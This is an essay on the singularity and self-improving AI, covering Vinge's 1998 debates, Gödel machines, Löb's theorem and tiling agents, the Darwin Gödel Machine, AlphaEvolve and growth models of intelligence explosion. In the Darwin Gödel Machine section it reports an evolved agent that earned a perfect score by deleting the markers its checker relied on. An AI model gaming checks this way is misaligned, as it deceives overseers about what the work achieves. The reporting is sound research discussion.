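Preparation would then be pointless, however terrible some of the outcomes were. It becomes worthwhile once there is reason to expect it to make even a small difference. Cutting the chance of human extinction from 20 per cent to 19, for example, would be worth a great deal, even though nobody could describe the world that followed.

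In *Re: The Singularity*, another message from the July discussion, Eugene Leitl (1998) warned of the opposite danger, that believing people can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth creates a "mirage" of sensible planning. He was right that a confident plan based on a bad forecast can do more harm than no plan. But this is an argument for cautious plans over confident ones, and it only makes sense if people know something about which plans are likely to work.

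### Vinge's reply

Vinge's critics in 1998 objected most to unknowability, but he thought the mild version of the idea was "still very credible". In discussing the goldfish comparison, he fairly restated Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He admitted, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this."

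He still had an intuition against it, but conceded that several of the points behind this intuition depended on what superhuman minds would be like, and particularly on an analogy with distributed systems. In a post of 19 September, Vinge explained how such systems might differ from people. Their processes are "labile", or easily changed. Vinge thought that if some of these processes were as powerful as a human mind, "weird things" would happen to the idea of a lasting self.

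Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is a horizon that nobody ever reaches. As people grow more intelligent, he wrote, they see further ahead and still think of themselves as human. Vinge replied that a person who became superhuman might see it that way, but he thought "horizon" suggested that the same person would exist before and after the change. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but he found it odd to say that the embryo had only moved its horizon.

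The loss of a lasting self would make superhuman minds harder to interpret. People usually explain one another's behaviour by asking what a person wants and believes, which works badly for a mind that often merges with others or splits in two. Still, people have learned a good deal about ant colonies and markets, neither of which has a self in the ordinary sense. Vinge's analogy is a good reason to expect familiar explanations to fail, but a weaker reason to think that no explanation would work.

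Vinge said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman mind has an ordinary conscious part and extraordinary intuition. To explain how such a mind might work, he borrowed from *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes a mind as a collection of many simpler agents. A superhuman mind would contain a far more complicated society of agents than a human one, with an "apex agent" at the top that made decisions based on what the lower levels sent up.

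Sullivan's comparison with companies is consistent with this. He wrote that the head of a large company has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing" by everyone below. An outsider could have a normal conversation with the chief executive and learn little about why the company chose one aircraft design over another.

The conscious part might not even know the real reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. If the apex agent were equally ignorant of its own intuition, its explanations could be clear and sincere but still wrong. On Vinge's level-headed view, a superhuman mind would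 be easier to talk to but not much easier to understand.

Hanson also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing the world after the singularity. Anders Sandberg had compared this scolding to religious thinking. Vinge did not rebuke the fans, but he wrote that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft. Hanson later said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

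### Universal explainers

Sullivan had a more theoretical reason for rejecting the strong version. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and unlimited memory. Faster or more elaborate parts save time but do not extend the range of problems it can solve. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions, so, Sullivan argued, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." But he immediately acknowledged that a person might run out of memory.

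A person can follow every step of a program without understanding it. In principle, she could run a neural network with a billion weights by hand. At one multiplication a second, she would need about 32 years to produce a single word, and she would still have no idea why the network produced that word.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, some minds may be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for that with computers and other tools. He regards the idea of a mind that humans could not understand even in principle as a version of the belief that parts of the world have no explanation, which he compares to belief in the supernatural.

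Deutsch's best evidence is the reach of science. The ancestors of modern humans had no need to understand stars or the inside of an atom, yet their descendants explained both with much the same brains. But a record of successes can't show that humans can solve every problem, since problems beyond human understanding would never appear in it. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that every type of mind probably has some problems it cannot solve, and that consciousness may be one of ours. Deutsch's universality is a reasonable conjecture, but Turing's result does not prove it, because Turing showed what a person could compute with unlimited time and paper, not whether she could find an explanation and recognise it as one.

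Even if Deutsch is right, people may lack the time and memory to understand something they could understand in principle. How much this matters depends partly on how well they can share the work. Suppose Vinge's million-times-faster mind spends one day, or 2,700 years of human thought, developing a theory. Reading is faster than discovering, so suppose studying the theory would take a person a hundredth of that time, or 27 years. Ten thousand people who divided the theory evenly between them could get through it in a day, and keep up with the mind indefinitely.

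Ten million such minds would need a hundred billion readers, far more people than exist. And few theories divide so neatly, because somebody has to see how the parts fit together. Psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Writing things down helps a lot, but a reader who has to look up each part of an argument may never grasp the whole argument at once. In Sullivan's own example, an old processor tries to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day. It could eventually succeed, but long after the codes had stopped being useful.

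By 2012, researchers at Moscow State University had used a supercomputer to work out perfect play for almost every chess position with up to seven pieces. One position takes 549 moves to win. Any beginner can see that each move is legal, but nobody can explain what most of them are for. Deutsch could answer that there may be no explanation to find, only a very long calculation, in which case a superhuman mind would not understand the moves either. Even if that is right, a person playing against them would still lose.

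### Predicting a stronger player

Chess also shows how people can predict a stronger mind without being able to follow it. Players have ratings based on their past results, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, her expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The stronger player's expected score per game is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, with a rating difference of 400 points, and 1/1.01, or about 0.99, with a difference of 800. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about nine points in the first case and one in the second.

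The weaker player still can't foresee the moves. If she could reliably predict her opponent's moves, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. Even if she had a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of her opponent's next forty moves, her chance of getting all forty right would be about one in a trillion. She can be almost certain that she will lose but have no useful idea how.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later named this combination "Vingean uncertainty", which applies to a machine that designs a more intelligent successor as well as to people. Vinge came close to the idea himself. In his reply to Nielsen, he recalled an earlier suggestion that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain impossible, but the suggestion was still a forecast of results without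 any account of the methods.

The chess prediction depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. A grandmaster who is letting her daughter win will lose despite her higher rating. A superhuman mind does not yet exist, so nobody knows its goals or has a record of past games from which to rate it. It also might not follow fixed rules. Even an accurate rating would only help predict who wins, and people affected by the outcome would care more about what happened to them.

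These objections refute the strong version of Vinge's claim. If people know a superhuman mind's goals, they can predict some results. Even if they don't, they can expect it to obey physical limits and probably to want resources. They may also come to understand many of its ideas, late and with help. The mild version is still plausible, and it is more serious than it sounds. People could lose the ability to foresee how the mind would act, or to check its reasons in time to object, and their remaining predictions would depend heavily on whether they had got its goals right.

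## Redesign by proof and redesign by trial

A system that changes the machinery behind its own intelligence can prove beforehand that a change will help, or make the change and measure the result. Proof requires a great deal of self-understanding, while trial requires very little. Theorists studied redesign by proof for years before engineers had a system that could usefully redesign itself by trial, and the theorists ran into a difficulty that faster computers do not remove.

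### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected score. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves. The score, or utility, is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

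u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen, given the machine's present state and surroundings.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the rewards, the cost of each computation and whatever its builders know about the environment. It then runs a loop:

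1. Generate a possible rewrite and an attempted proof about it.
2. Check whether the proof establishes the target theorem, which is that making this rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone.
3. If it doesn't, keep searching.
4. If it does, carry out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 2 is strict because the value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected score from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher, while further searching would bring the expected score to 130, so the machine would reject the rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes the test "globally optimal", though only relative to the axioms, the available resources and the original method of search.

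The design has stayed theoretical, partly because proofs are hard to find. If each step of a proof has ten possible continuations, a proof of 30 steps is one among 10³⁰ candidates. Schmidhuber's searcher avoids listing them all by testing short programs that generate proofs, and he shows that its running time grows at the best possible rate. But that result ignores constant factors, so the searcher could still be a trillion times too slow. The machine may rewrite its searcher to remove the delay, but the slow searcher must first find the proof that permits the rewrite.

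Real environments also don't come with axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that writes code with the help of a language model. An extra testing tool might help or confuse the model, depending on how engineers trained it, and nobody can prove which.

Gödel's own results set a further limit, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even a machine with unlimited computing power would therefore have to pass up some good rewrites. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who wrote that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either." But people often adopt improvements without proof. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands, years before germ theory explained why it worked.

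### Trusting a smarter successor

A system that makes itself smarter also faces Vingean uncertainty, because it has to judge a successor whose actions it can't work out in advance. Fallenstein and Soares named reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection" in their 2015 report of that title for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They explain in the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, has to reason about its successors in general terms.

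In the usual model of a rational agent, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each action, weights each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the best average. This model doesn't help an agent value a smarter successor, because the agent would have to list what the successor would do in every situation.

A proof can cover every case without listing them. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move without knowing which moves it will make. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They thought real agents were unlikely to work this way, but they considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

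### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 draft paper on research by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A tiling agent is one that will approve building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build one fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

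Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. This is surprising, because anyone who relies on T presumably believes that whatever it proves is true. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, which Gödel's method makes possible:

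1. Choose L so that T proves L is equivalent to (□L → P).
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, and the two together give P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Combined with step 2, this means T proves □L → P.
4. By step 1, that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can verify that it has proved L, so it proves □L, and from step 3 it proves P.

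If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose an agent A acts only when T proves that the action leads to A's goal. A is deciding whether to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same system T. Let S(b) mean "action b leads to the goal".

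1. A can't work out which actions B will take, so it needs an argument that covers all of them.
2. By reading B's code, A can prove that B takes an action b only if □S(b).
3. To conclude that B's actions lead to the goal, A needs □S(b) → S(b) for every action open to B.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only where it already proves S(b). T would therefore have to prove that every action open to B leads to the goal, including burning down the laboratory.
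5. T proves no such thing, so A can't approve B.

A relies on T's proofs whenever it acts, but can't prove within T that relying on them is safe. This obstacle arises even though nothing is wrong with B. A Gödel machine would meet the same obstacle if its argument for adopting a new proof searcher depended on everything that searcher would prove being true. It could still approve a rewrite for other reasons, such as a proof that the new code gives the same answers in less time.

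### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy gives each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After a hundred generations, however, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Each generation also has to rely on weaker mathematics than the one before, even as it becomes more intelligent.

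Logicians have also looked for chains of approval that can continue forever, but these can lead to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It proves that tomorrow's successor will make sure of this, so it does nothing today. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

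Another approach replaces proof with probability, so the agent gives up certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can, in principle, hold almost perfectly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm, the logical inductor, that gradually comes to trust its own future beliefs. The algorithm needs too much computing power to be practical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they are little help to an agent that must decide about a single successor now.

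Real machines can't search through endless proofs, but that limit alone doesn't free them from the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing power.

A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* thought the theory treated self-modification as too separate from everything else, since almost any learning changes the learner and existing algorithms constantly modify themselves without proving anything first. Defenders of proof reply that a system might rewrite itself a huge number of times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the system's goals, the goals have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, but practically no chance of surviving a billion.

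That calculation assumes the damage is permanent. A system that keeps its earlier versions and tests each new one can survive frequent mistakes if the tests detect them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proof with an experiment. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks. This agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

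1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scorers that have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on a small set of programming tasks, and gives promising agents a larger set.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

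The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They then tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark each had not evolved on.

| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
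| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains are real but probably smaller than the headline figures. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that helped to pick the winner, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent, against 30.7 on the full set. Choosing the top scorer from many candidates favours lucky ones, so the 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench may also be a little high. Zhang and colleagues note that language models have probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training. That affects the first agent too, so it can't easily explain the improvement. The 4.5-point gain in the last row is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

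Two comparison runs suggest that self-modification and the archive both matter. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so later agents' gains in coding could not improve how changes were made. Scores rose early and then flattened. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, the best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two drops in score. Natural selection rarely allows such drops, but an archive does because it can keep low-scoring agents for later modification.

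The machine's discoveries were modest. It gave agents a way to view part of a file and to replace a single piece of text. It also had them attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had checked, but scored below the best commercial systems.

The researchers held fixed the most important part, the language model's weights, as well as the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The system altered the tools and working methods around the model, much as scientists have improved their methods while keeping the same brains. The table also shows that switching the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the evolved agent another 9.5 points, a gain that did not come from the search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own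 training script and so update the model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

Testing also rewards whatever raises the score. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to use the machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect these claims. The researchers found this by inspecting the agent's code, which they could do because the archive recorded every change.

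### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar method to other programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system then draws a parent program and some other past attempts from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which suggest edits. It runs the edited program, scores it and adds promising results to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection", in which the language model produces the mutations and the evaluator measures fitness.

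AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7² = 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent.

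AlphaEvolve also slightly improved the training of Gemini, the model it is built on. It found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation used in training, which made that calculation 23 per cent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 per cent, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The change made Gemini cheaper to train, but not more intelligent.

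The models' suggestions and the repeated testing both contribute to AlphaEvolve's results. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the paper, reports that results got significantly worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and kept prompting the models with the original program. Results also got worse when they used only small models. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used small models and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but this fits the idea that a model that makes better suggestions needs fewer trials.

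People still decide what counts as success. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced the system, reported that the company had set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. Both can be true because many mathematical problems come with an obvious score, which other problems often lack.

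### Loosening the fixed parts

Later systems change some of what the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A mediocre agent can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well. The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

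Another project, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls the result "fully open-ended", which is somewhat overstated, because editing that procedure doesn't by itself change the model that proposes the edits.

The method has also spread beyond the laboratory that developed it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google first offered AlphaEvolve to selected Google Cloud customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

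Google DeepMind reports in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it regularly uses the system to help design its next AI chips. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the silicon. AlphaEvolve had proposed a change to an earlier circuit, and engineers verified that the circuit still worked correctly. Proof and trial can be combined in this way because checking a finished design is often much easier than foreseeing it.

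### What happens to the dividing line

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that, in practice, a system can successfully redesign itself without understanding how it works. Its language model uses test records to propose changes, so the search is partly informed. But the system keeps a change because of its score and doesn't need a correct explanation of why it worked. Random editing would be much slower, since most random edits break a program.

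No single line therefore separates natural selection from minds that redesign themselves. One could be drawn at self-redesign and another at self-understanding. The Darwin Gödel Machine has crossed the first in a small way, with less skill than the best human engineers. The Gödel machine comes closest to the second, but it exists only as a theoretical design. AlphaEvolve has crossed neither, since it mostly improves other programs and needs no model of itself, yet it has beaten the best human results on some narrow problems.

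A superhuman mind that arose by trial would still meet Vinge's definition. But the sudden leap he expected depended on machines testing ideas internally, and a system that improves by trial can go no faster than its tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or roughly one every four hours. Faster computers would shorten that, since the tests are programs. They would do much less to speed up the testing of a new chip, which a factory has to make first, or of a change in a system's goals that does harm only years later.

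## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

A system that redesigns itself by trial has to wait for the results of its tests, but each improvement might help it find the next one sooner. I. J. Good thought this feedback would end in an "intelligence explosion". Whether it does depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In 1998 Robin Hanson described the picture he thought some people had in mind, which was a single engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter and then does so again. Suppose the first gain takes 100 days. If every gain takes the same amount of work, the smarter engineer finishes the second in 99 days and the third in 98. The thousandth takes about seven minutes. The total is

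100 × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = 100 × 101 = 10,100 days,

so an endless series of gains fits into less than 28 years.

If each gain is also 1 per cent harder than the one before, the engineer improves exactly as fast as the job gets harder. Every gain then takes 100 days, and growth is merely exponential, with ability doubling about every 19 years. If each gain is 2 per cent harder, each takes about 1 per cent longer than the last. The engineer then adds roughly the same amount of ability every year, so the yearly percentage increase keeps shrinking.

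### The growth equation

These cases all fit one equation:

dI/dt = k × Iᵖ

Here I is intelligence, k sets the starting pace, and p measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. Hanson's engineer has p = 2 if the work stays equally hard, p = 1 if it gets 1 per cent harder each time, and p = 0 if it gets 2 per cent harder. With I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, the equation gives these values:

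| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | No finite value |

After one year the three curves are almost the same, so an observer would need very accurate measurements to tell a coming runaway from growth that is already slowing down.

When p is above 1, the equation breaks down after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. For p = 1.1 that is a century, so a runaway in the mathematical sense need not be fast. A p above 1 means only that the growth rate keeps rising for as long as the equation applies.

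### Evidence from chips

Hanson thought that improvement gets harder over time, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average scores on intelligence tests rose at a steady rate throughout the twentieth century, even though a smarter population should have been better at finding ways to teach. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

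Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested a very different outcome, in a passage that Hanson quoted in the posts by Finney and colleagues. Yudkowsky imagined computers as intelligent as people working on faster computers. They need two years to double their speed. Because they then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year of outside time, and the one after that takes six months. The whole series adds up to four years.

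Hanson replied that if the amount of thinking set the pace, hardware should have improved faster as the world's population tripled after 1930, but it had not. He also did not expect that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had offered the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. Damien Sullivan pointed out that the feedback was already happening, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next and probably could not do so without it.

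Later research supports Hanson on the difficulty. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Yet chipmakers did hire those researchers, and the doublings continued. The number of human researchers can't grow at an ever faster rate, because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. If the researcher is a program, a version that needs half the computing power lets twice as many copies run on the same machines. Research effort then grows with every success, which never happened in the chip industry. Hanson's evidence shows that ideas get harder to find, but it can't show whether a workforce that grows this way would grow fast enough to compensate.

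### Slower collaborators

Max More doubted that a very fast mind could use all of its speed. It would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need the cooperation of slower minds. If thinking takes up a share s of a research project and becomes f times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f).

If thinking takes 90 per cent of a project's time and experiments take the rest, a tenfold speed-up in thinking makes the project about five times faster. A millionfold speed-up makes it only about ten times faster, because the experiments take as long as before. In the growth equation, p would fall as the mind improved, so a runaway could begin and then stall.

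This applies best to weak superhumanity. A mind that was better as well as faster might choose more informative experiments and need fewer of them. Max More also granted that millions of fast minds working together would make impressively swift progress, but he still expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

He argued separately that a superhuman mind would need money and the help of companies to change the rest of the world, and he pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. This is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but a weaker reason to expect slow self-improvement, since a program that improves itself inside one data centre needs few collaborators. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he said a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it.

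### Murphy's Counterpoint and the choice of scale

Vinge's own reason to doubt runaway self-improvement was "Murphy's Counterpoint", his rule that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. He introduced it by asking his critics to imagine writing an essay in 2050 about why the singularity had obviously been impossible all along. In that essay, the Year 2000 bug would be just the first famous failure.

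Even this rule allows some feedback. Let S be the effectiveness of software and H the power of hardware, so that S = c × log H. Now suppose better software also helps to design hardware, so that the growth rate of H is proportional to S:

d(log H)/dt = aS, which gives dS/dt = caS.

On this assumption, Vinge's rule prevents a runaway in software but still allows exponential growth, with p = 1. If each hardware doubling also gets harder, as Bloom and colleagues found, p falls below 1.

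Vinge left open how to measure the effectiveness of software, and the choice of measure can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. A chess program that gains 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten. If it gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly and that ratio grows exponentially, though both describe the same play. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that it grows linearly or exponentially means little until somebody chooses a scale and explains why that scale matters.

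### Chalmers and his critics

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument in steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is, AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
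3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after that.

Each step holds unless something interferes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for AI+.

The last step relies on the proportionality premise, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, a machine 49 generations after the first is more than a hundred times as intelligent. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never passes about 21 per cent. The premise also puts no limit on how long a generation takes, so it could be true even if AI++ takes centuries.

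As support, Chalmers noted that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed. But Turing worked before anyone had invented the modern computer. An equally able person today has to look for something harder, so a comparison between people at one moment is weak evidence of the returns over many generations.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much cognitive ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself, and he looked for evidence in human evolution. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection kept enlarging it over millions of years, so the benefit of extra brain tissue to survival and reproduction must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. Yudkowsky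 saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns.

That is decent evidence that intelligence has no special barrier near the chimpanzee's level. It doesn't measure how much work redesign takes, because natural selection got no better at designing brains as the brains improved. Some of the payoff came from language and culture, which made a large brain more useful. Yudkowsky presented the returns as an open research problem and did not claim to have calculated them.

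In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and a culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. His example was a human brain in an octopus's body, which would probably not survive long on the sea floor. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. He judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

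Yudkowsky replied that humans do far more than chimpanzees largely because their brains are different. The two positions are partly compatible, since culture may explain most of what a person can do, but a chimpanzee raised in a human home still doesn't learn engineering. Chollet's point about science is more useful here, but it has the same weakness as Hanson's evidence from chips. The scientists were people, and their numbers didn't rise automatically with each discovery.

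The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not provided. In his view, good ideas become harder to find, some part of the process usually becomes a bottleneck, and physics limits how far hardware can improve. He added that exponential growth in computing power had brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

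The evidence from chess is less damaging to the case for a runaway than it looks, because linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the ratio of scores. The point about ideas also needs more support than a record of human research, for the same reason that applied to Hanson. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a runaway, because a growing workforce of programs doesn't remove them and may reach them sooner. Thorstad's call for better evidence is also fair, since neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky had measured p.

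### Forethought's estimates

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tried to put a number on the feedback. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a quantity called r, the number of times that software becomes twice as efficient when the total research effort so far doubles. They supposed that AI did all the research and that the supply of chips stayed fixed. In the simplest version of their model, the value of p for software efficiency is

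p = 2 − 1/r,

so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. This corresponds to p from −0.5 to about 1.7, a range that includes both a rapid slowdown and a runaway. At the middle value, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take about nine times as long as the first.

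The researchers ran many simulations with different values of r, of the initial speed-up from automation and of the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. The limits of software are the least certain part. To estimate them, the researchers interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's, then asked others to review the guesses. In an online discussion, one of the two researchers agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

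Software is only one way for AI to speed up its own progress. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill analyse three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps to build more chip factories. The software loop could run on existing machines, while the other two have to wait for manufacturing or construction.

### A threshold for acceleration

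The most detailed attempt so far to measure the feedback is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists and AI researchers. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean such different things by it. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, some mean growth faster than exponential, and others mean research without any human involvement, according to *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note two of the same researchers wrote for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems.

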